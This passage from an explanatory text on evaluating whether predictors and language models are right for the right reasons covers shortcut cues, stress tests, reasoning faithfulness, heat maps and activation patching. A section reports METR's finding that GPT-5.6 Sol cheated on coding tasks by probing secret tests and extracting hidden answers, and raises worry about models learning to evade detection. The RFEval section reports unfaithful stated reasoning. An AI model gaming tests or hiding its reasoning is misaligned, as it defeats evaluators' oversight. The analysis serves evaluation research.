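The predictor described earlier follows either shape or background, and each cue is right in 95% of ordinary images. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a correct answer supports the view that the predictor follows shape. It is the probability of that answer if the predictor follows shape, divided by its probability if the predictor follows the background.

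| Test images | Correct if it follows shape | Correct if it follows background | Likelihood ratio for a correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95% | 95% | 1 to 1 |
| Backgrounds chosen at random | 95% | 50% | 1.9 to 1 |
| Backgrounds that point to the wrong class in 95% of images | 95% | 5% | 19 to 1 |

The likelihood ratio multiplies the evaluator's starting odds. In the earlier set of tied predictors, 30% followed shape and 70% followed the background, so the starting odds on shape were 3 to 7. One correct answer on an image with a misleading background raises the odds to 57 to 7, a probability of 89%, and two raise the probability to 99.4%. A wrong answer on such an image lowers the odds by the same factor. With random backgrounds, the evaluator needs five correct answers in a row to get more evidence than one correct answer with a misleading background provides.

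Multiplying the ratios assumes that mistakes on different images are unrelated. Ten photographs of the same object against the same wall provide much less evidence than ten unrelated ones.

A predictor may also side with shape in only a fraction q of the conflicts. If the two cues still err independently, its accuracy on the images with misleading backgrounds is

0.05 + 0.90q

A score of 77% therefore suggests that the predictor follows shape in 80% of conflicts. The evaluator can use the score to estimate how much the predictor relies on each cue, which is more informative than a pass or a fail.

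### A cue nobody thought of

Suppose there is also a third cue. The two kinds of object were photographed with different cameras, which gave the pictures slightly different tints, and the tint is also right in 95% of images. If the evaluator replaces the backgrounds but leaves the tint unchanged, a predictor that follows tint will score 95% on the altered images, the same as one that follows shape. A correct answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1 between the two predictors.

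Suppose the starting probabilities are 30% for shape, 60% for background and 10% for tint. After ten correct answers on the altered images, background is practically ruled out, leaving 75% for shape and 25% for tint. More correct answers on such images would not change these probabilities, because only a test that changes the tint can separate shape from tint. An evaluator who never thought of tint would have started with only shape and background, and would now be almost certain of shape, even though the test gives no evidence for shape over tint.

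Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, found an overlooked cue in a common test of language models. To check whether a model prefers, say, option A in multiple-choice questions, evaluators can move the correct answer to each position in turn and measure how accuracy changes. The prompt usually begins with a few solved examples. Nowak and colleagues moved the correct answers in those too, so the examples revealed the position of the correct answer to the real question.

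To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions out of random words, each with four random options and a "correct" answer chosen at random, so guessing should score 25%. None of the 13 openly available models they tested averaged below 40%, and some had median scores above 95%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS explicitly used the answers to the solved examples in its reasoning, whereas Qwen3-8B consistently scored above 50% without mentioning them. Replacing the letters with identical dashes and having the models write out the chosen answer in full removed much of the cue but not all of it. Several models fell close to 25%, but others still had medians of about 50%.

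### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

During the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way and used both shifted and matched images to find out what the networks relied on. Their study, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

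One of their datasets imitated those behind the reported successes. Its 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while its 112,120 negative ones came from a single hospital in the United States. Any consistent difference between the positive and negative sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The other dataset, from the region of Valencia in Spain, had 1,596 positive X-rays and 96,270 negative ones.

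Networks trained on the first dataset performed well on its held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did poorly on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positive and negative examples came from the same region.

DeGrave and colleagues then checked whether something other than shortcuts could explain the loss. Scientific papers tend to print X-rays that show the disease clearly. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labelled positive might have had nothing visible on their X-rays. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the loss remained. Simpler models did no better, so the network's complexity didn't explain the loss either.

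Matched images helped identify the shortcuts. X-rays carry a small marker for the left or right side of the body, and its style differed between the sources. The researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image. The marker more common in positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other marker lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of an image also raised the odds, which suggests that the networks relied on differences in how patients were positioned.

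Other shortcuts could still work at new hospitals. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex in both datasets. If the disease were more common among men in both places, a network could gain accuracy from sex alone, and the shifted test would not detect this. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease. This assumes that shortcuts explain all of the lost half, but a network that relied on signs of disease in the lungs might also lose some accuracy if the new images were of poorer quality. The marker experiment is stronger evidence because only the marker changed.

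### Medical questions without their pictures

Large language models now answer medical exam questions that include pictures. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the pictures from two sets of multiple-choice questions, named after the medical journals *NEJM* and *JAMA*. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | NEJM, with pictures | NEJM, without | JAMA, with pictures | JAMA, without |
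| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2 | 25.3 | 38.2 | 32.6 |

These results show that a high score on the JAMA questions is weak evidence that a model can interpret medical images. They aren't enough to show that the models used shortcuts, because many questions describe the patient's symptoms, and a good doctor could answer some of them without the image.

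Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. With five options, guessing should score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the pictures and 37.7% without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini also scored between 33% and 38% without the pictures. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without them because it often refused to answer.

The next test replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones taken from other questions. Without the pictures, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20.0%, or chance, once all four wrong options had changed. Its earlier advantage must therefore have depended on the original options. The model may have memorised the questions, many of which are online. It may also have guessed from the options themselves, since examiners tend to choose wrong answers that resemble the right one. With the pictures, the same change raised GPT-5's accuracy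 from 66.3% to 90.9%, presumably because the irrelevant options were easy to rule out.

The evidence from shuffling the options is weaker. Without pictures, GPT-5's accuracy fell by ten questions, from 37.7% to 32.0%. Gu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of shortcuts. With pictures, its accuracy rose by eight questions, which they attribute largely to chance or to the picture making the wrong options less distracting. The two changes are nearly the same size, so chance could explain much of either. The fall is somewhat more convincing because every model tested showed it, but the models all answered the same 175 questions.

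In the last of these tests, Gu and colleagues replaced the picture in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. They conclude that the models rely on learned associations between pictures and answers. But a model that had memorised the original answers would have got almost all of the altered questions wrong, so scores of about 50% mean that the new pictures often changed the models' answers. Gu and colleagues concede that some of the new pictures may have been harder to interpret.

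All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to newer ones. Gu and colleagues found that newer models did better than older ones even under the stress tests, though they called the gains modest.

### An irrelevant passage in an economics exam

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested thirty-eight language models on matched versions of sixty graduate microeconomics problems. One version of each problem contained an extra passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. Each model attempted each version ten times, five with a request for an explanation and five without, which gave 45,402 scored answers.

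The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, with an interval of about 8 to 18. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with it, one by 27.3 points. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, improved by 0.2 points, well within the margin of error. Its overall accuracy was average, so its stability is not evidence that it understood the problems better than the others.

| Models | Correct without the passage | Correct with it | Fall in points | Share of correct answers lost |
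| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 that reason before answering by default | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| 16 that can reason but don't by default | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| 5 with no reasoning mode | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection, because the differences in points lost are small enough to be due to chance. This is less clear from the last column, where models with no reasoning mode lost a much larger share of the answers they would otherwise have got right, although there were only five such models.

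A model cannot lose accuracy on a problem it never solves. In about a fifth of the model-problem pairs, the model was wrong on all ten attempts without the passage. Excluding those pairs raises the average fall in accuracy to 17.1 points. A small fall therefore suggests robustness only if the predictor does well on the unaltered inputs.

The mistakes were also hard to spot. When Akimitsu asked for explanations, the final answer followed from the written reasoning almost as often with the passage (84.6% of responses) as without it (85.9%), although the reasoning was wrong more often with the passage.

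Akimitsu cites a 2024 study that had already found accuracy losses of up to 65% when a single irrelevant clause was added to school arithmetic problems. The new experiment found the same problem in much later models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.7 Max. Qwen3.7 Max was the most accurate overall and one of the least affected. Across all 38 models, however, accuracy without the passage was not correlated with the size of the fall, so we can't assume that models released since then will be less affected because they are more capable.

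### One test cannot stand in for another

A predictor that passes one stress test can fail another. D'Amour and colleagues gave their 100 BERT models a dozen stress tests of language inference and compared how the tests ranked them. The ranking on HANS, the test for grammatical shortcuts, correlated only between −0.1 and 0.2 with the rankings on the other tests, which included misspelled words, antonyms and numerical reasoning.

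If scores are roughly normally distributed and two tests have a rank correlation of 0.1, whichever of two models scores better on one test has a 53% chance of also scoring better on the other. The chance is 67% at a correlation of 0.5 and 80% at 0.8.

Random error probably doesn't explain these results, although it can make correlations look weaker than they are. The antonym and spelling tests each came in two versions, which used different genres of text to check for the same weakness. For both tests, scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.8, so they were reliable enough to reveal a strong relationship where there was one. Scores on two tests that add meaningless phrases to the sentences had moderate correlations, of 0.4 to 0.5. Scores correlate to the extent that the tests check for similar weaknesses.

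These models all came from one pipeline and had nearly the same i.i.d. score. The tests would probably agree more if the models differed widely in quality.

Weak correlations mean that developers may have to retrain many times to get a predictor that meets several contracts. Suppose there are five unrelated contracts and half of the predictors a pipeline returns meet each one. Only one predictor in 32 will meet all five, and a predictor that has passed four tests still has a 50% chance of failing the fifth. D'Amour and colleagues add that a stress test result applies to the individual trained model, not to its architecture or training method. Developers therefore can't assume that a retrained model will pass the same tests.

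### When the altered input is at fault

A predictor may fail a stress test because the alteration changed the right answer or made it impossible to see. Suppose that replacing the backgrounds accidentally blurs the object in one image out of five, so that a predictor that follows shape has to guess there. Its accuracy will be

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%

The formula above would give q = 0.9 for this result, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the predictor follows the background in a tenth of conflicts. To avoid this mistake, the evaluator can have people label the altered images without seeing the originals. If people also do worse on them, the alteration has made the images harder, and the evaluator should compare the predictor's score with the human score. Gu and colleagues' test with substituted pictures needs a similar comparison.

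When removing the picture makes a question unanswerable, the best response is arguably to say so. Accuracy is the wrong measure for a contract that requires the model to admit when it can't tell. As Gu and colleagues point out, GPT-4o's score of 3.4% may therefore reflect better behaviour than GPT-5's 37.7%. When they replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", accuracy rose by 5 to 8 points, which suggests that the models treated it as an easy option to eliminate.

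The predictor may also be reacting to the editing itself. Evaluators can check for this by making an equally large change that should not matter, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped random patches of the X-rays. Akimitsu compared problems with and without the extra passage, so some of the fall could come from the added length. Adding 37 words of plainly neutral text would help separate the two effects. Akimitsu keeps the problems private to keep them out of training data, but provides them to researchers on request. Anyone who hasn't seen them has to rely on the author's judgement that the passages leave the answers unchanged.

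Evaluators also need to know that a test would detect the shortcut if it were there. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a later study of COVID-19 X-rays, trained networks to detect differences in contrast and sharpness. The researchers tested these detectors before using them on public datasets. On images without an added difference in sharpness, the five sharpness detectors had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. When the researchers added such a difference, the detectors separated the two groups perfectly. A negative result from a detector that has passed both tests is more informative than one from an untested detector.

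How realistic the inputs need to be depends on the conclusion being drawn. An artificial image with a misleading background can show which cue a predictor follows even if no such image would occur in practice, as long as control images show that the predictor isn't just reacting to the artificiality. To estimate how often the predictor will fail in use, a test needs each kind of input to appear about as often as it does in practice. The loss in everyday use would depend on how often people's questions contain misleading passages, so the 12-point fall in the economics exam does not predict it.

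## Can explanations or inner workings show why a model was right?

Researchers can infer a predictor's reasons from how its answers change when its inputs are altered. They can also ask a language model to state its reasons, read the reasoning it writes before it answers, or examine the calculations inside it. These methods can reveal a cue that nobody had thought to alter. But an explanation can be wrong even when the answer is right, so the explanation must be tested separately.

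### Right answers from unintended rules

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) studied the rules behind answers to ConceptARC, a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few demonstrations, pairs of grids before and after a transformation. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. There are ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", and three test grids per puzzle, for a total of 480 tests. In the text version, the digits 0 to 9 stand for colours.

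In one puzzle, the input is a row of coloured cells, and the right output is a single cell in the colour of the middle one. A human participant and OpenAI's o3 both produced this rule. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead produced a rule that finds the digits that appear least often, sorts them, and takes the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. This rule fitted all the demonstrations and gave the right answer on the test.

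Two invented rows show how the rules can give the same answer or different ones. In the text version, blue, red, green becomes 1, 2, 3. Each digit appears once, so Claude's rule picks the second smallest, 2, which stands for red, the middle colour. If the row is blue, green, red (1, 3, 2), Claude's rule still picks red, but the middle colour is green. The designers meant the digits to be arbitrary names for colours, so a rule that sorts them works only by coincidence.

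Beger and colleagues sorted the rules into three classes. A rule was correct and intended if it captured the designers' idea, correct but unintended if it fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and incorrect if it didn't fit them. One researcher classified each rule and a second reviewed the decision. When four people independently classified a sample of 192 rules, pairs of them agreed on an average of about 85% of the rules.

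The table gives results for models that received the puzzles as text and could run Python code. The last four columns group each solver's correct grids by the rule behind them.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
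| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Humans | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini were therefore based on unintended or incorrect rules, compared with 19% of those from Claude and 7% of those from people. The human figure rises to 9% if we leave out the rules nobody could classify.

o3 got more grids right than the human participants, but its lead disappears if a correct answer also has to come with the intended rule. By that standard o3 scores 55% (0.756 × 0.727). People score at least 54%, and about 67% if their unclassified rules were like the rest.

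We can also use the published percentages to check whether the rules mattered for the answers. o3's grid was correct about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule, which by definition fitted every demonstration. The figures are 95% and 54% for Gemini, and 77% and 36% for Claude. Hard puzzles may produce both unintended rules and wrong grids, so the rules may not cause the whole difference. Still, someone who read the rules would have a much better idea of which answers to trust.

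Some unintended rules would also pass more tests of the same kind. In one puzzle, the solver had to find the bottom shape in a pile of overlapping shapes. Claude picked the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of its cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. This presumably works because the shapes on top hide some of the bottom one's cells. Beger and colleagues found that the rule would also have given the right answer on the puzzle's other test grids, but would fail on very similar puzzles where the bottom shape isn't the least dense.

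### Right rules, wrong grids

When the models saw the puzzles as images, their accuracy underestimated how well they found the concepts. o3 gave the intended rule on 40.0% of the tests but the correct grid on 29.2%. Gemini gave the intended rule on 23.5% and the correct grid on 5.8%, and for Claude the figures were 14.4% and 6.9%.

The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. The researchers found such mistakes in 49% of o3's responses and 77% of Gemini's on the image tests they could assess. Cognitive scientists call this competence without performance. The competence doesn't help a user who needs correct grids, but a developer learns from it that better vision would help more than better reasoning about the concepts.

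The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study. Nobody could classify 19% of the rules, and the researchers had no human rules for wrong grids. The participants saw only images, so they had no digits to exploit. People might use similar shortcuts if they received the puzzles as text.

The rules also varied from one attempt to the next. Beger and colleagues gave each model 48 of the text tests three times, without Python. The overall share of rules in each class hardly changed, but a model's rule stayed in the same class all three times on only 54% to 56% of the tests. The study is therefore much better evidence of how often a model relies on unintended rules than of how it will solve a particular puzzle.

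All three models date from 2025, and Beger and colleagues did not classify the rules of newer ones. However, they ran a preliminary experiment on the later GPT-5.2, in which they replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ! and ?. On the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the broader collection on which ConceptARC is modelled, accuracy in two runs fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. The puzzles were otherwise unchanged, so GPT-5.2 probably relied on the digits too. Some of the fall could have another cause, since grids of punctuation may be harder for a language model to process.

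### Does the answer follow from the stated reasoning?

The rule a model writes down may not be the one it used. Beger and colleagues checked for this by comparing the models' rules with their output grids, and the two matched in more than 90% of cases in every setting they examined. But a rule can match the output without having produced it. Given the row 1, 2, 3, a model could sort the digits, answer 2, and then write "take the middle colour", and the rule would still match the grid.

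Agreement between a model's answer and its stated rule is better evidence when the candidate rules produce different grids. If a model answers the row 1, 3, 2 with red and says that it sorted the digits, the sorting rule explains its mistake, but the middle-colour rule does not.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the output. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested faithfulness by changing a model's reasoning and checking whether the answer changed with it. They used 12 openly available reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. For each of 7,186 questions in fields such as mathematics, programming and law, they had o3 write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. They placed this argument at the start of each tested model's reasoning, let the model continue, and compared the result with its normal response.

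Han and colleagues count a model as faithful on a question only if it meets three conditions:

1. Each part of its normal response supports the same conclusion as what came before, unless the model explains what was wrong with the earlier part.
2. The same is true of the altered response, including the planted argument.
3. The planted argument changes either the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its final answer.

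They apply the test only where the planted argument contradicts the model's normal conclusion, since otherwise there would be no change to look for.

In an invented example, a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pencils and sells 20 pencils, leaving 76. The planted argument multiplies 12 by 8 to get 86 and concludes that 66 remain. A model that continues from this argument and answers 66 is faithful but wrong. If it accepts the argument for 66 but then answers 76, its answer is right, but the model is unfaithful because the answer contradicts its reasoning. Han and colleagues call this a silent correction.

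A model also fails the third condition, read literally, if it points out the multiplication error and returns to 76, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. Most users would want that response, so a low score does not always mean the model did something wrong.

The models were unfaithful in 49.7% of the cases tested. Qwen3-32B was the most faithful, passing 73% of the time, and Magistral-Small was the least, at 26%. Faithfulness was lowest in programming (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest in law (70%). Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to repair an error to finish a calculation, which makes silent corrections more likely, whereas a legal question often allows several defensible arguments.

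Reinforcement learning also seems to reduce faithfulness. In two families of models, Han and colleagues compared versions trained only on worked examples with versions that then went through reinforcement learning, which mostly rewarded a correct final answer in the right format. Faithfulness was 60% without reinforcement learning and 46% with it in one family, and 61% and 51% in the other. The reward doesn't require the answer to follow from the reasoning, so training can weaken that connection without lowering the reward.

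Accuracy was a poor guide to faithfulness. After adjusting for differences between models and between tasks, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 between the two, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.31. The interval includes a modest positive correlation, but even that would be too weak to use for deciding which models' reasoning to believe.

Contradictions were comparatively rare in the normal responses, and most failures appeared only after the researchers had planted an argument, so the figure of 49.7% doesn't mean that half of what these models write in ordinary use is unfaithful. A model may also treat an inserted mistake differently from a step it produced itself. The results may not apply to commercial models, because their providers often prevent outsiders from editing the reasoning.

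RFEval's method can still show that the written reasoning affects the answer, which the ConceptARC check can't. In the puzzle with the coloured row, a researcher could plant the sorting rule in a model's reasoning about 1, 3, 2 and see whether the answer changed from green to red. Even if it did, something unwritten might also have influenced the answer.

### When the process changes the score

Sometimes evaluators can't settle on a score until they have examined how a model reached its results. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model can complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people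 from a few minutes to a day.

METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested on the same software.

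| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

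The three methods can give different success rates for the same results. Suppose a model solves three out of ten tasks by permitted means, cheats on four, and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards the four tasks. The 30% is the share of jobs that a user would get done properly. It may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of the four by permitted means if it had found no way to cheat. The 70% is accurate for the test but misleading for work where the loophole is absent, like the test score of a skin classifier that reads surgical ink.

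All of this depends on catching the cheating. METR had access to the model's raw reasoning, and it welcomes OpenAI's practice of not training models against that reasoning, which reduces the pressure on a model to conceal its intentions. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The same problem arises for the judge models that Wang and colleagues rewarded for giving the reasons people give, because once developers train a model on its explanations, a good explanation is weaker evidence of how the model decides.

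OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, so METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, though it says the review changed none of its conclusions.

### Heat maps and Clever Hans

A neural network playing the Atari game Pinball exploited a loophole. It nudged the virtual table so that the ball kept rolling back and forth over a high-scoring switch, and it never used the flippers. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, noticed this using heat maps, which colour each pixel of an image by its influence on the network's output. The maps highlighted the switch but not the flippers.

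Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts from the output and passes it back through the network until every pixel has received a share. If f(x) is the output for the image x and R_p is the share of pixel p, then

Σ R_p = f(x)

An output of 10 for "horse" might divide into 8 from a caption in the corner, 1 from the animal and 1 from everything else.

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two image classifiers, a neural network and an older kind of model called a Fisher vector classifier, on a standard set of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test accuracy. On pictures of horses, the neural network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag there, and nobody had noticed that the tag distinguished them from the other pictures. The researchers compare such models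 to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people around him.

The heat maps led the researchers to suspect that the older model relied on the tag, and they then confirmed it by editing the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older model's "horse" response but hardly affected the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

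Reading heat maps one at a time is slow, and people can miss things, so Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program that groups similar heat maps across a whole dataset. They used it to find that the older model had four ways of recognising a horse picture: by the horse and rider, by hurdles and other riding equipment, by the tag in upright pictures, and by the tag in wide pictures.

The program also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had looked sound on horses. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of images that weren't square. On aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes of object.

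Later work applied the approach to other models. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses explanations to debug and improve image classifiers. *Chemical and biological language models in molecular design* describes networks that predicted fairly accurately how strongly drug molecules bind to proteins. The developers concluded that the networks had learned how the molecules and proteins interact. Control calculations and an analysis of explanations for the networks' predictions later showed that the predictions came largely from memorised molecules. Memorisation could still give accurate predictions because similar molecules often bind to the same protein with similar strength.

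A heat map can show at most which parts of an input influence the network's output, and it reveals little about what the network uses in those parts. If a map highlights the animal in a photograph, the network may be relying on the animal's shape, its texture or the camera's tint. Heat maps are most useful when the shortcut is in a separate part of the image, as a tag would be.

### Does the heat map depend on the model?

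A heat map that highlights a horse looks reassuring, but a horse is also the most conspicuous thing in the picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, asked whether common heat maps depend on the network at all. The simplest such map is the input gradient, the output's sensitivity to each pixel. For a model with two inputs,

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

the gradient is (w₁, w₂). If training had produced other weights, the map would be different, as it should be for an explanation of that model.

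Adebayo and colleagues used two tests. In the first, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the new maps with the original. In the second, they trained a network on the same images with shuffled labels, so it could only memorise its examples and did no better than guessing on new images. If a method produces much the same map for the normally trained network as for the one with random weights or shuffled labels, the map can't explain what the normally trained network learned.

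Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, a method that measures importance in the network's last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a network or training data.

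Results were mixed for methods whose map is the gradient multiplied by the input, or something close to it. After randomisation, the values in the map no longer matched the original in sign, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture because of the multiplication. A black pixel has the value 0, and 0 times any gradient is 0, so the map of a white digit on a black background can show only the digit, whatever the network has learned. For certain networks, one version of LRP is equivalent to this product. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore needed the edited pictures to make their case, because a persuasive heat map alone would have been much weaker evidence.

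*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticises the randomisation test because its outcome depends on the images. The paper used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, Guided BackProp highlighted the right object and passed the test because its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. So a method can fail the test on one dataset and be informative on another. The researchers also know which object the map should highlight in these artificial tasks, which they don't know for ordinary photographs.

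Passing the randomisation test is a minimum requirement, because it shows only that the heat maps depend on the model's weights. A program that used the weights to generate meaningless speckles would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to the heat maps of a new image classifier, finds that they change a great deal, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". To establish that a highlighted region matters, someone has to change that region and observe the output.

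### Which puzzles look alike inside a model?

Researchers can also study the network's internal values directly, without a heat map. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, looked for ConceptARC's intended concepts inside several openly available models. They first wrote a program that generates new puzzles from three parts: a layout of objects, a selector that determines which objects to change, and an action that changes them, such as recolouring or moving. The resulting collection, ConceptARC-100, has 1,600 puzzles, 100 for each of the 16 concepts.

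A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Mondorf and colleagues recorded the hidden states just after a model had processed a puzzle's third demonstration, when it should have had enough information to work out the rule. They did this with eight sets of demonstrations per puzzle and averaged the results.

They then measured which puzzles had similar hidden states. For recolouring, for example, the separation score is the probability that a puzzle involving recolouring has a hidden state closer to that of another recolouring puzzle than to that of a puzzle without recolouring. If the hidden states had nothing to do with recolouring, the score would be 50%.

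In Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate model Mondorf and colleagues tested, separation by action peaked at 73.4%. At the same layer, separation was 64.5% by concept, 62.5% by layout and 57.7% by selector. Puzzles with the same action may simply look alike, so they repeated the comparison using only puzzles with similar grids. Separation by action fell slightly, to 71.6%, while a measure based on visible features alone reached only 60%.

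The model therefore grouped the puzzles by operation more than by the concept they were meant to test. This doesn't show that it solved them for the wrong reasons. A solver has to know the operation to produce the grid, and 8 of the 16 concepts, such as "clean up", are themselves operations. The model may also have represented "inside and outside" in a form that a measure of overall similarity misses.

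A clear internal structure doesn't guarantee good answers either. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a much smaller network, VARC, on the demonstrations alone. Its internal values separated the puzzles by action even more sharply, at 86.2%, but it got only 17.6% of the test grids right, compared with 63.5% for Qwen3.5-27B. Qwen3.5-27B did not reliably apply whatever it had recognised in the demonstrations. Each puzzle had ten test grids, and it solved at least one in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

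This kind of analysis can show that the network contains information about the operation, but the network may not use that information to produce the answer. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they have not shown that the models rely on these groupings.

### Changing the inner workings

Researchers can test whether a network uses some piece of internal information by changing only that piece. In activation patching, for example, they run the network on one input and save part of its hidden state. They then run it on a second input, replace the same part with the saved values, and let the network finish.

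Suppose a researcher wants to test whether the earlier predictor follows shape or background, and believes that a certain group of its internal values carries the background. The researcher uses two photographs. The first has a background typical of class A, and the second shows an object with the shape of class A in front of a background typical of class B. The researcher saves the background values from the first photograph and inserts them while the predictor processes the second. The predictor's answer changes from B to A if it follows the background, and stays A if it follows shape.

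As in a test on altered inputs, the researcher needs a control. Here the control is a set of equally large but irrelevant values, which should have little effect. It also helps to predict the new answer in advance, because a change to the predicted class is much stronger evidence than a change to some other class.

Han and colleagues describe activation patching as a way to find which hidden states carry a particular concept and how replacing them changes a model's behaviour. They cite a 2025 study by Dumas and others that used it to find representations of concepts that don't depend on the language of the text. Mondorf and colleagues propose a similar experiment for the puzzles. A researcher would shift the hidden state for one puzzle towards the group that involves, say, moving objects, and see whether the model then moved the objects in its answer. They leave this to future work, so we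 don't yet know whether the groups affect the answers.

Yang and Park also intervened on inner workings in their experiment with city coordinates, in which weak models improved after copying a strong model's internal representations. The experiment showed that the representations helped the weak models learn a new task, but not what a trained model relied on for a particular answer, which patching is designed to test.

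Patching could establish that particular internal values cause particular answers, but the researcher still has to decide what those values represent. If the values thought to carry the background also carry the camera's tint, inserting them changes both, and a researcher who overlooks the tint may credit its effect to the background. A negative result is also hard to interpret, because the network may hold the same information in a second place that the researcher left untouched.

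The method also requires access to the network's internal values, which outside evaluators of commercial models often lack. They usually have to work with the text the model writes, and sometimes they can't edit that text.

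## Does a predictor need the intended reasons to be trusted?

Outside evaluators often can't establish why a predictor gives the answers it does. Some philosophers and doctors think good evidence about its behaviour is enough to trust it, and point out that medicine has long relied on drugs whose workings nobody understood. Others reply that people who don't know a predictor's reasons can't tell which change in conditions will make it fail.

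### Two grounds for trust

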